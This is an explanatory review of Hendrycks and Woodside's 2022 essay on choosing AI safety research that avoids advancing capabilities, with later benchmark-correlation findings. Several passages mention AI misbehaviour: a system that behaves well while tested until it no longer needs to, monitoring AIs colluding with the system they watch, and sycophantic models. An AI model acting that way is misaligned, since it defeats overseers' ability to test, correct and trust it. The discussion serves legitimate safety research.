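# Hendrycks and Woodside on safety research that avoids advancing AI capabilities

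## The essay and the argument it makes

"Perform Tractable Research While Avoiding Capabilities Externalities" is a 2022 essay by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside on how to choose research projects in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control of AI systems. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend that safety researchers work on problems where they can make measurable progress with current systems, and that they avoid making AI more capable in general as a side effect. They call this side effect a capabilities externality. Their main concern is existential risk, or x-risk, the risk of an event that would permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential. They fear that safety research may bring such an event closer if it also speeds up AI.

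The essay appeared between 9 May and 10 June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released. It was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. Hendrycks was finishing a PhD at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked on measuring the reliability of deep learning systems. The essay is the fourth post in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series that grew out of several months of conversation between Hendrycks and Woodside. They planned six posts but didn't publish the one on how to do good research.

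The series has three pillars:

- **Machine learning precedents.** Machine learning researchers have a strong record of solving technical problems by breaking distant goals into small, measurable ones, so safety researchers should work in the same way.
- **Minimal capabilities externalities.** Safety research that a large community is to take up must not advance general capabilities.
- **A sociotechnical view.** Preventing a catastrophe also takes good incentives, procedures and safety culture in the organisations that build AI.

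Hendrycks and Woodside wrote the series because they were dissatisfied with both of the main kinds of safety work they saw in 2022. The older kind was mathematical and theoretical. It studied dangers from a future superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human, and often tried to work out what would make such a system provably safe. Hendrycks and Woodside thought this work had made little progress. The theorists still disagreed about what to study, their field could not absorb many new researchers, and deep learning is poorly suited to the exact, universal mathematical descriptions they wanted.

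The newer kind came from established safety teams, including those in companies, that worked directly with deep learning systems such as large language models. Hendrycks and Woodside welcomed the way these teams ran experiments and learned quickly from the results, but were bothered that the work was often hard to tell apart from ordinary research on making models better. A few teams working this way might do only limited harm, but they did not think a whole field could safely do so. They also thought that both theorists and company teams paid too little attention to the social side of safety.

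### Some terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of scoring the answers, and a *metric* is the score itself. ImageNet, for example, is a benchmark of labelled photographs, and its usual metric is accuracy, the share of photographs that a model labels correctly. A safety metric is a number that stands for some safety property.

Hendrycks and Woodside define *general capabilities* as abilities that are useful across many tasks, which excludes skills for a single application, such as climate modelling. Their list includes prediction, classification, efficiency, data compression, reasoning, planning, optimisation and recursive self-improvement (an AI improving its own design). It also includes "helpfulness" and "executing clear instructions", which company alignment teams were deliberately trying to improve. Under this definition, much of those teams' work counts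 as capabilities work.

*Anomaly detection* means detecting when an input is unlike anything in a model's training data. An image classifier shown an unfamiliar species will normally label it as one of the species it was trained on. With a good anomaly detector, the system can instead pass the picture to a person or use a cautious default. *Adversarial robustness* is the ability to keep giving correct answers when someone has deliberately altered the input to cause a mistake. In images, the alteration can be too slight for a person to see.

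*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Usually, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

### The argument in steps

Hendrycks and Woodside do not number their premises, but their case comes to this:

1. Useful safety work needs feedback from real systems.
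2. Work on real systems can raise their general capabilities, even when the researchers are aiming only at safety.
3. Greater general capabilities both help and harm safety.
4. Many tractable lines of safety research avoid this side effect.
5. Researchers can measure whether a particular method avoids it.

Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that safety researchers should choose lines of research that avoid advancing AI capabilities, and should report how their methods affect capabilities as well as safety.

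The case for feedback takes up more than half of the essay. In it, Hendrycks and Woodside discuss tail impact (the very large effect of the few most successful projects) and criticize asymptotic reasoning, their name for judging safety work by imagining an unlimited or perfect future system. They argue that nobody knows what kind of system a superintelligence will be, so people who study one in the abstract rarely find out whether they are making progress. They still call theory a useful exercise, but say it should not be the basis of every research agenda.

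The problem described in the second premise arises in experimental work. Suppose a team wants a language model to respect human preferences, and trains it on people's ratings of its summaries, answers and code. People prefer smarter models, so the training will tend to reward general competence as well as whatever else the team intended. Research on cooperation between AI systems carries a similar risk, because a team that trains agents to do well in games where everyone can gain may mostly end up with agents that plan better.

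Greater capability does not always make systems safer, as Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explain in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which presents the same ideas to mainstream machine learning researchers. A model that understands the world better is less likely to cause harm by accident, because it can foresee more of the consequences of its actions, but it is also better able to cause harm if its goals are bad or somebody misuses it. A system that plans further ahead might take more care to avoid irreversible steps, but it can also pursue more ambitious ends. Both texts draw on an old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues, under which an agent can be quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. A gain in general capabilities therefore has a mixed effect on safety, and the researcher who produced it cannot simply count it as progress.

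The fourth premise makes the advice practical. If every experiment on real systems advanced capabilities, researchers would have to choose between useless safety work and dangerous safety work. Hendrycks and Woodside say that more than a dozen lines of research avoid this choice. They note that almost no paper on adversarial robustness has improved accuracy on ordinary inputs. Work on anomaly detection often looks for better ways to extract warning signs from a finished model, which doesn't make the model more capable. When safety research needs stronger models, safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to build them, since many people already work on advancing capabilities.

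Finally, Hendrycks and Woodside want researchers to measure a method's effects rather than rely on intuition. They say a team should test its method on both a safety metric and a stand-in for general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet or reward in Atari games.

The conclusion has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers improve the balance between safety and capabilities, which would permit some gain in capabilities so long as safety gains more. They suggest that those who want to be more cautious avoid capabilities externalities altogether. Hendrycks and Woodside lean towards this stronger version, but say there may be more reason to accept advances in capabilities if safety research one day becomes impossible without them. They also do not ask anyone to make models less capable, because developers would be less likely to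 use a method that did so.

### Ratings, questionnaires and funding

The next post in the series, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), turned the advice into a list of twelve research areas to work on. It rated each area from one to three dots for importance (how much the work would reduce risk if it went well), neglectedness (how few people were doing it) and tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring). Woodside and Hendrycks included only areas where they thought researchers could avoid capabilities externalities, and briefly analysed how for each one. They did not give these externalities a dot rating. The table gives the ratings as numbers and condenses the analyses.

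| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability | Expected effect on general capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-averseness (AI that does not gather more power than it needs) | 3 | 3 | 2 | Lowers them by default |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 | Easy to avoid if researchers keep honesty apart from accuracy |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 | Avoidable if researchers do not model preferences about tasks |
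| Value clarification (AI that does moral philosophy) | 3 | 3 | 1 | Small if the work stays within moral philosophy, otherwise possibly high |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 | Almost none for images; attacks written by people seem to improve text models |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 | Very little, since most work leaves the model fixed |
| Interpretable uncertainty (confidence estimates that people can rely on) | 2 | 1 | 2 | None by default |
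| Trojans (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) | 3 | 2 | 2 | Unlikely |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 | None so far |
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 | Little; mostly engineering |
| Machine learning for better decisions by political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 | Uncertain; the area is tentative for this reason |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 | Some risk if researchers merely make agents better at games |

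The dots are rough judgements, based on quite different kinds of reasons. For neglectedness, Woodside and Hendrycks sometimes counted citations. The most cited paper in anomaly detection had a little over 1,000, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000. They described what researchers were then doing in value clarification in one word, "Nothing." Transparency research, which tries to understand the inner workings of models, got the lowest mark for tractability because the field had plenty of money and people but had, in their view, repeatedly missed its own goals.

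In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed an "x-risk sheet", a fifteen-item questionnaire that authors could fill in for their own papers. The first eight items concern long-term effects, such as which hazards the work reduces and whether commercial competition would lead developers to drop the method. The next six concern capabilities. Authors explain how their work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, then name a way it might nonetheless hasten capabilities or existential risk. They tick one box if the work helps with anything on the essay's list of general capabilities, and another if general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predicts how well people do at the task. The last item is for anything not covered by the others.

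The paper includes completed sheets for five studies, some of them by Hendrycks and Mazeika. One of theirs is Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with labels for the morality of players' actions. Researchers use it to test whether an AI agent behaves decently while pursuing a high score. In answering how this work might speed up AI, they admit that they modified a widely used software library to generate text more efficiently from GPT-2, an early language model. They judged this contribution to general capabilities minor, because other tools already offered similar speed-ups, and left the box for it unticked.

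Their sheet for a well-known paper on adversarial training raises the opposite worry, that nobody will use the method. Adversarial training makes image classifiers robust by training them on deliberately altered pictures, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and makes training considerably more expensive. Even so, they record that other researchers had found it improved the overall performance of language models.

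Researchers could soon win money for this kind of analysis. Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, announced a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS 2022, one of the field's main conferences, with $100,000 in prizes. Half of that was for researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, offered a much larger sum, $20 million over two years, in partnership with two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. In its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (27 February 2023), NSF welcomed work on anomaly detection and on inspecting models' internal logic. It ruled out proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", and gave accuracy on standard tasks as an example of such a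 metric.

That clause is similar to the essay's rule but narrower. It excludes projects whose safety benefit comes mainly from better ordinary performance, but not those that improve safety directly and raise capabilities as a side effect. NSF required every project description to have sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation, but did not require applicants to estimate their project's effect on general capabilities in any of them. NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, although Woodside and Hendrycks's list includes adversarial robustness.

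NSF later announced $10.9 million for eleven projects. In one, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison design algorithms that recognise data from outside the normal distribution, which is anomaly detection in the essay's sense. Two deal with generative AI. Most of the others concern autonomous vehicles, robots, power systems or safety guarantees for reinforcement learning.

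## What makes safety research tractable

Hendrycks and Woodside begin by describing three processes that can produce very large research results: multiplying factors, preferential attachment and work at the "edge of chaos". Such results are called tail impact, after the long tail of a statistical distribution.

### Where tail impact comes from

A researcher needs time, drive, computing power, good collaborators, creativity and taste in problems. Hendrycks and Woodside think such factors often multiply each other. Suppose output is the product of five of them, and a typical researcher scores 1 on each. Someone who scores 1.5 on all five produces 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, times as much. If the factors added up instead, the same person would produce only 1.5 times as much. When factors multiply, one very low score can also outweigh several high ones. A researcher who scores 1.5 on four factors but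 0.1 on the fifth, perhaps because meetings take up nearly all their time, produces about half as much as the typical one.

Hendrycks and Woodside conclude that nobody should choose researchers for a single quality. A team of mathematics olympiad medallists may do worse than one with more varied skills. They offer no data on how closely the factors' combined effect matches their product, so the figure of 7.6 is only an illustration.

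Preferential attachment is the tendency of those who already have something to get more of it. A well-received early paper brings collaborators and funding, which make the next paper easier, so Hendrycks and Woodside advise researchers to try to do very well early in their careers. But the same process can also amplify luck, so that a few papers get most of the attention. If two papers are equally good, the one that people happen to notice first may end up with far more followers, so fame is a poor guide to how much a project has reduced risk.

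Problems at the edge of chaos lie between those that are too confused for anyone to make headway and those that people understand so well that the easy gains are gone. Hendrycks and Woodside put much of the work on "futuristic" risks at the confused end. They suggest asking:

- Has the area moved a lot in the past year, or have people started to describe the problem differently?
- Is it hard to guess which changes to a method will work?
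- Is there a new and coherent approach that few people have explored?
- Has anyone nearly made something work?

Hendrycks and Woodside also suggest keeping a list of ideas that fail today, in case a change in the field makes them workable. These questions help researchers find areas where progress is likely, but a fast-moving area of capabilities research would also do well on all of them, so researchers still have to ask separately whether progress would make AI safer.

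The essay's model example is designing a metric. Without one, researchers struggle to tell whether they are making progress. Once someone has designed a good metric, many teams can compete to improve their results on it, so the designer has steered their effort. Hendrycks and Mazeika include measurement in what they mean by tractability. They consider a problem more likely to be tractable if it has measurable benchmarks and researchers are improving their scores on them.

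A metric needs correct answers to score against, though, and these may be missing where the danger is greatest. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, makes this point in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). When people can read a record of what an AI did and judge whether it was bad, they can fix the fault and test again. They can't reliably make that judgment about a system smarter than they are.

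### Starting early and changing the scaling laws

Hendrycks and Woodside give several reasons not to wait until dangerous systems exist:

- Designers make many of the important choices early. A 1984 report for the US Department of Defense put the share of safety-critical decisions that fall early in a system's development at about 75%. The internet's first designers paid little attention to security, and engineers have been patching it ever since.
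- Flaws take time to surface. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem for years before one of them found the mistake.
- Research goes through stages. People have to notice a problem, define it, measure it, try solutions and revise them, and later work builds on what they find.
- In a crisis, politicians reach for the ideas that are already available. Simple, well-tested safety methods should be among them.

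The 75% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a report about buying aircraft. An aircraft's basic design can last for decades, while AI developers replace their models often and sometimes change how they train them. The argument from stages is stronger, since a metric or method can remain useful after developers replace the models it was first tested on.

Starting early also gives researchers more time to change scaling laws. A scaling law is a regular relation between the resources that go into a system, such as data or computing power, and how well the system performs. In a common form, the error rate E falls as a power of the computing power C:

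E = a × C⁻ᵇ

This relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, where *a* sets the intercept and *b* the slope. If *b* is 0.1 for a safety error, such as the share of dangerous inputs that a detector misses, halving the error by scale alone takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as much computing power. An idea that doubles *b* to 0.2 reduces that factor to 32, and one that cuts *a* in half halves the error with no extra computing power.

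Hendrycks and Woodside want safety to improve faster with scale relative to capabilities. They say that a different kind of supervision can change the slope of this improvement, and a different architecture can change the intercept. One of their examples is iGPT, an early attempt to apply the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models, to images. This approach needed an impractical amount of computing power until researchers at Google Brain found they could cut each image into patches. Another example is the Go program AlphaGo, which they say improved mainly through better ideas. Both examples support the claim that ideas can matter more than scale, but they come from capabilities research and don't show whether safety researchers can find equally powerful ideas that don't also make models more capable.

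### What another nine is worth

Hendrycks and Woodside treat safety as something that people can keep improving, and think that small-looking gains can matter a great deal. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% safe adds less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it cuts failures from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Hendrycks and Mazeika count such gains in "nines of reliability". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

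k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 99.9% is three nines and 99.99% is four. Each further nine makes failure ten times less likely. Over 1,000 independent uses, a system with three nines has about a 37% chance of never failing, while one with four has about a 90% chance.

Hendrycks and Mazeika think extra reliability still matters for existential risks, even at levels that would be good enough for most products, because a single failure is permanent. If catastrophes come at random and at a steady rate, each extra nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) makes civilisation last ten times as long on average, so they say the returns do not diminish steeply.

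That holds for a risk that people face repeatedly. If most of the danger lies in one event, such as the first release of a particular system, raising reliability from 99.9% to 99.99% lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 0.09 percentage points, whereas raising it from 90% to 99% lowers the chance by nine. The calculation also treats failures as random, but an adversary may be able to search for the one input in 10,000 that defeats a safeguard.

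### The case against asymptotic reasoning

People who reason asymptotically may reject a safeguard because an infinitely powerful adversary would break it. They may also decide not to work on a safety problem because they expect future AI to be good at everything. Hendrycks and Woodside grant that this reasoning comes from good intuitions, but say it rules out a lot of useful work.

Safety research often draws on Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. The law originally held that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. For example, if developers reward an AI for the number of people smiling, it may find ways to produce smiles that have nothing to do with happiness.

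Some people draw the much stronger conclusion that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) formulate this as the "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" in *Extinction Risks from AI*. They don't take a position on whether it is true, and suspect that any model realistic enough to test it may be too complicated to analyse.

Hendrycks and Woodside object that a strong enough version of Goodhart's law would mean there is no safe way to direct a powerful AI. That would be terrible news, but it doesn't show that the strong version is false. Their better reply is that other actors can push back. Companies pursue profit, sometimes by unpleasant means, but in many countries governments stop them from having their rivals' leaders murdered. The designers of the US constitution likewise set ambitious people to check one another. For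 AI, Hendrycks and Woodside propose counteracting systems such as lie detectors, AI watchdogs, artificial consciences and filters that block attempts to gain power. They also want developers to keep refining an AI's goals, so that the errors in them shrink, or become harder to exploit, as the AI gets better at optimising.

Whether a defending AI can counteract an attacking one depends on the capabilities of both. If one side's capabilities grew without limit and the other's did not, that side would always win. Hendrycks and Woodside say that the gap between the two sides' capabilities matters, as does the difference between their rates of improvement. Future AI could therefore be very good at defence and still fail to stop attacks, because it may be even better at attack.

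The rifle example in *A theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance* shows why a comparison should include both offense and defense. Accurate long-range rifles let an assassin fire at a president from half a kilometre away, but the Secret Service could change how it protected the president. Someone who considered only the rifles would overlook that response and predict many more assassinations.

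Research on cyberattacks does not settle whether AI will favour attackers or defenders. Andrew Lohn, in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), lists nine advantages for each side. Attackers need only one success and can choose whom to strike and when, while defenders shape the networks they protect and can monitor them. CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, also finds no single answer. The Center for a New American Security is more worried in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), because AI tools still have technical faults and a failed attack usually harms the attacker less than a failed defence harms the defender. This evidence supports Hendrycks and Woodside's claim that there is no decisive reason to expect offence to run far ahead, but it does not show that defence will keep up.

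The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared controlling an AI to writing tax law, where someone clever enough finds a loophole however carefully people draft the rules. Hendrycks and Woodside agree that fixed rules are fragile, but they point out that the law also uses standards, such as "reasonable" and "good faith", which a judge has to interpret. They say that when a murderer escapes conviction, it is usually because the evidence was poor or was weighed wrongly, and rarely because of a gap in the definition of murder. Neural networks can learn such vague concepts, so one AI could judge another by standards.

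A neural network used as a judge can be fooled, which is one reason Hendrycks and Woodside want more research on adversarial robustness. They accept that standards can restrain an AI only if it is not too much more intelligent than its judge.

Military and computer security specialists face capable enemies but rarely look for a perfect defence. Even RSA, an encryption method used across the internet, has not been proven unbreakable. Hendrycks and Woodside similarly recommend that AI researchers make bad behaviour harder, make safety features cheaper, and combine several imperfect defences. Together, these measures only need to make attacks difficult enough, even if attacks remain possible.

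Combining defences can help a lot if they fail independently. Five layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through one in 100,000. But if all five rely on similar neural networks, one trick may get past them all, and the share of attacks getting through could be much closer to one in ten.

### The case for assuming the worst

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, published *AGI Ruin* (2022) at about the same time as the essay. He thinks people could solve alignment as they solve other scientific problems if they had a century and unlimited retries. But he argues that they will have to get it right on the "first critical try", because if they fail, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. He expects that try to depend on methods as immature as the sigmoid, a function most researchers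 used in neural networks for decades before the field discovered and adopted a simpler one that worked better.

Yudkowsky isn't asking for perfection either. A later summary of *AGI Ruin* describes an AI as aligned if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe. Hendrycks and Woodside's criticism of people who demand airtight guarantees therefore doesn't fully answer his argument.

Hendrycks and Woodside reply that although extinction either happens or doesn't, its probability can lie anywhere between zero and one, and careful work can lower it. Yudkowsky could accept this. They disagree about whether experiments on present systems can teach people how to lower the risk from much more capable ones. A system that knew it was being tested might behave well until it no longer needed to, and measurements until then would all look reassuring. Kay, a participant in SERI MATS, a training programme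 for AI safety researchers, objected that the series' previous post recommends tinkering with real systems but barely explores how that would work on a deceptive one.

Assuming the worst can make a problem easier. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst, which he thinks people often confuse. A commenter on the post adds that the worst case is often far easier to think about than realistic ones. A defence that works against every possible attacker works against the real one, so nobody has to predict what the real attacker will be like. This counts against treating worst-case work as intractable in general, but it helps less in deep learning, where Hendrycks and Woodside expect proofs of safety to be very hard to find.

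In the only comment under the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader pointed out a further problem with the counteracting systems: a group of AIs that watch one another is itself an AI system, which somebody has to align. Part of the answer may be that a lie detector is easier to get right than a general agent because its job is much narrower. But a narrow tool may not be enough, because according to *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis*, a defending AI needs at least all the relevant capabilities of the AI it defends against.

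Hendrycks and Woodside concede that the watchers might collude with the system they are watching. They call this a more serious concern than an inherent advantage for offence, and hope that research on honest AI will make it less likely. Yudkowsky thinks that if there were twenty superintelligences with different goals, they would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

Hendrycks and Woodside also concede that nobody should expect to restrain a system far more intelligent than all the others. They advise preventing such a gap, but MIRI (2025), in *The Problem*, expects AI to pass quickly from human level to far beyond it. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

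*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives a more hopeful answer: no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself, because each generation of AI only has to align a slightly more capable successor. This would avoid a large gap in capability, but small risks add up over many steps. If each handover had a 99% chance of success, a chain of 100 would have only about a 37% chance of succeeding throughout, unless later generations could find and repair the mistakes of earlier ones.

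## How to tell whether safety work also raises capabilities

### The two-step test

Ordinary progress in AI can improve safety metrics, so a better score does not by itself show that safety researchers have achieved anything extra. Hendrycks and Woodside point out that pretraining and self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data without human labels, improved several measures of robustness and uncertainty. The developers of those techniques were mainly trying to advance capabilities.

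Hendrycks and Mazeika define a capabilities externality by comparing three models. A researcher starts with model A and tries to raise its safety score. Model B scores higher than A on safety and the same on general capabilities, while model C scores higher than A on both. The rise in general capabilities from A to C is the externality.

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend two measurements:

1. How much does the method improve the safety metric?
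2. How much does it change scores that tend to go with general capabilities?

To interpret the results, a researcher also needs to know how safe models of a given capability usually are. Suppose model A is typical, and the method moves its capabilities score from C to C′ and its safety score to S′. If f(C′) is the usual safety score at the new level of capability, then

capabilities externality = C′ − C

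differential safety progress = S′ − f(C′)

Hendrycks and Woodside illustrate this with a chart that plots image classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet against their skill at anomaly detection, measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). An anomaly detector gives every picture a score for how unusual it looks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary picture, so guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gets 100%.

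More accurate classifiers tend to detect anomalies better, so a team can make apparent safety progress just by training a better classifier. But extending the trend beyond the data to perfect accuracy gives a rough estimate of only about 88% AUROC. At that level, a detector would still misrank about 12 in every 100 pairs of one normal and one anomalous example. Doing better would take methods that improve anomaly detection more than the trend predicts from accuracy alone.

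In a hypothetical example, AUROC usually rises by 0.3 points for each point of accuracy, and a typical classifier has 80% accuracy and 82% AUROC. A new method raises these to 82% accuracy and 87% AUROC. The accuracy gain alone would have raised AUROC to 82.6%, so the other 4.4 points are differential safety progress. The method satisfies the weaker version of the essay's rule because it improves the balance between safety and capabilities. It fails the stronger version because accuracy also rose by two points.

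The test is only as reliable as the metric it uses to represent general capabilities. For example, ImageNet accuracy would not show that a method halves the cost of training, although Hendrycks and Woodside list efficiency as a general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask whether a method *can be used* to raise capabilities, which is harder to determine. A team may see no gain in its own small model but publish an idea that someone else later uses to build a stronger one.

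### Splitting up safety goals

Some safety goals combine several things, only some of which advance capabilities. Hendrycks and Woodside split truthfulness into three:

- **Accuracy** is having correct beliefs.
- **Calibration** is reporting them with the right confidence. When a well-calibrated weather model gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days.
- **Honesty** is reporting beliefs as the model represents them internally.

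Hendrycks and Woodside count accuracy as a capability, and calibration and honesty as safety goals. A model that pursued truth as far as it could would be a general research assistant, which people would probably use to develop stronger AI. Researchers who want models that don't mislead people can avoid contributing to that by working on honesty directly.

Hendrycks and Woodside also distinguish preferences from values. Preference learning mostly relies on user ratings, much like those that companies had long collected to improve translation, advertising and search. People's preferences can also be inconsistent or badly thought out, and may not carry over to the unfamiliar world that very capable AI would bring.

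Hendrycks and Woodside would rather have researchers work on *machine ethics*, which tries to build AI that acts on moral considerations such as wellbeing, autonomy, promises and the wrongness of lying. These considerations contain much less information than user ratings about how to write a good summary or program, so Hendrycks and Woodside expect this work to be far less likely to raise capabilities. One of their goals is a "moral parliament", a part of an AI system that would evaluate proposed actions using several ethical theories and refer uncertain cases to people. They also warn that machine ethics, like preference learning, can raise capabilities. For example, an AI that evaluates actions by their consequences needs to predict those consequences, so a team might build a better general predictor.

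### The 2024 measurements

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested judgements of this kind across many models. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capabilities as an improvement in safety. Hendrycks was the senior author and contributed the idea, so the study is not an independent check on the essay.

They tested 27 base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 26 chat models, which have had further training to answer users. They first put the models' results on twelve capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. After rescaling every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, they found the first principal component, PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. The capabilities score of model i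 is

Capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number captured about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. They then scored every safety benchmark so that higher means safer, and calculated its capabilities correlation, which is its Spearman rank correlation with the capabilities score. The correlation is 100% if the models rank in the same order on both, −100% if the orders are opposite, and near zero if they are unrelated.

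Among chat models, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A safety benchmark that correlates about as strongly with capabilities is hard to tell apart from another capabilities benchmark. Ren and colleagues called correlations below 40% low.

The table compares Hendrycks and Woodside's judgements with these measurements for chat models and image classifiers. The calibration figures are correlations with accuracy on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge), and the image figures are correlations with accuracy on ImageNet.

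| Research goal | Judgement in 2022 | Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning preferences about tasks | Likely to raise capabilities | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Truthfulness: accuracy | A capability | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Truthfulness: calibration | A safety goal | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Truthfulness: honesty | A safety goal | No direct test | – |
| Machine ethics | Far less likely to raise capabilities | ETHICS | 82.2% |
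| Machine ethics | Far less likely to raise capabilities | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Adversarial robustness | Almost never improves accuracy | ImageNet-A | 97.9% |
| Adversarial robustness | Almost never improves accuracy | PGD | −41.8% |

The results fit the essay best on preferences and truthfulness. MT-Bench and TruthfulQA correlated with the capabilities score almost as strongly as the capabilities benchmarks, whose correlations averaged about 83%. In MT-Bench, a language model grades conversations by standards meant to match human preferences. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

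Calibration came out as a separate property, but only with the right metric. RMS calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The Brier score, another common metric, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. For yes-or-no judgements, if c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is the average of

(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

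and lower is better. The first term is the calibration error and the second depends on accuracy. A model that is 60% sure and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that is 95% sure and right 95% of the time. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05, so the more accurate model looks five times better calibrated. Even RMS calibration error was not always clearly separate from capabilities, since its correlation with accuracy reached 47.9% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

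The essay was only partly right about machine ethics. ETHICS, an earlier benchmark by Hendrycks and others, tests whether models recognise everyday moral considerations, and scores on it tracked capabilities as closely as TruthfulQA scores did. MACHIAVELLI measures how much harm agents do and how much power they seek in text adventure games. More capable models tended to do slightly worse on it, though scores differed little between models. They also did worse on a test of sycophancy, which measures whether models repeat back the answer a user seems to want (−66.8%). Models seem to learn more about ethics as they become more capable, without becoming more inclined to act on it. Ren and colleagues also make this distinction, but warn researchers not to rely on it without measuring.

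Tests of adversarial robustness also differed in whether scores rose with capabilities. Better classifiers did better on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult. But more accurate classifiers tended to be less resistant to PGD (projected gradient descent), which calculates tiny changes to a picture that will mislead a classifier. Results for text models were similarly mixed. Scores on ANLI, an older test built from examples that had fooled earlier models, had a correlation of 81.5% with capabilities. For resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, prompts that try to get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse, the correlations were between −28% and −43%.

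About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were highly correlated with capabilities. Developers can use such benchmarks to present an ordinary improvement in capabilities as safety progress. Ren and colleagues give the example of BBQ, a test of social bias that includes both ambiguous questions and versions that supply the missing information. The versions with the added information mostly test reading, and scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capabilities, but Google DeepMind reported these scores as a safety result for its Gemma models. The correlation for the ambiguous questions was −37.3%.

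Ren and colleagues left out anomaly detection, trojans and transparency because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks, so they did not retest the essay's main example.

### What a correlation across models can show

These correlations show whether more capable models score better on safety, while the two-step test checks whether a safety method makes a model more capable. A correlation and the two-step test can give different results in either direction. A team might improve a model's TruthfulQA score by training it to admit ignorance, with no effect on its reasoning, even though more capable models usually do better on that benchmark. Another team might make a model harder to jailbreak by improving its general understanding of language, even though capability and jailbreak resistance are not usually correlated.

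Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. Researchers in this area often use GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, to test whether people can get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. Scores on GPQA had a 77.7% correlation with capabilities, and Ren and colleagues conclude that many methods developed this way are actually capabilities work. But the correlation doesn't show whether a better method of supervision would make the model itself more capable. An experiment could hold the model fixed and measure how often its supervisors reach the right answer.

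The PGD figure comes closer to a test of safety work. Many of the classifiers behind it share an architecture but differ in their adversarial training. ResNet-50, for example, appears with fourteen different settings. The correlation therefore partly reflects the effect of training for robustness, and it supports the essay's claim that this work does not raise accuracy.

Ren and colleagues mainly use correlations to decide where safety researchers should work. If a property improves as models grow, capabilities researchers will deliver it anyway, so safety researchers can do more good on problems that persist or get worse. Hendrycks and Woodside have a different reason for avoiding such work, which is that they fear speeding up AI. Ren and colleagues' reasoning can fail if a property improves with capability too slowly to arrive in time, or if the benchmark misses the cases that matter most.

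A high correlation between a safety measure and capabilities can be a sign that safety research has succeeded. If every developer adopts a technique that makes larger models more robust, robustness will start to rise with capabilities. Ren and colleagues welcome this outcome and say researchers could then move on to other problems.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that the correlations may only reflect how AI has developed so far. Newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so capability and safety scores can rise together without either causing the other. If developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, more capable models could start to score better on a benchmark where they now score worse. The reader added that anyone could lower a benchmark's correlation with capabilities by choosing to test models that had received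 more safety training.

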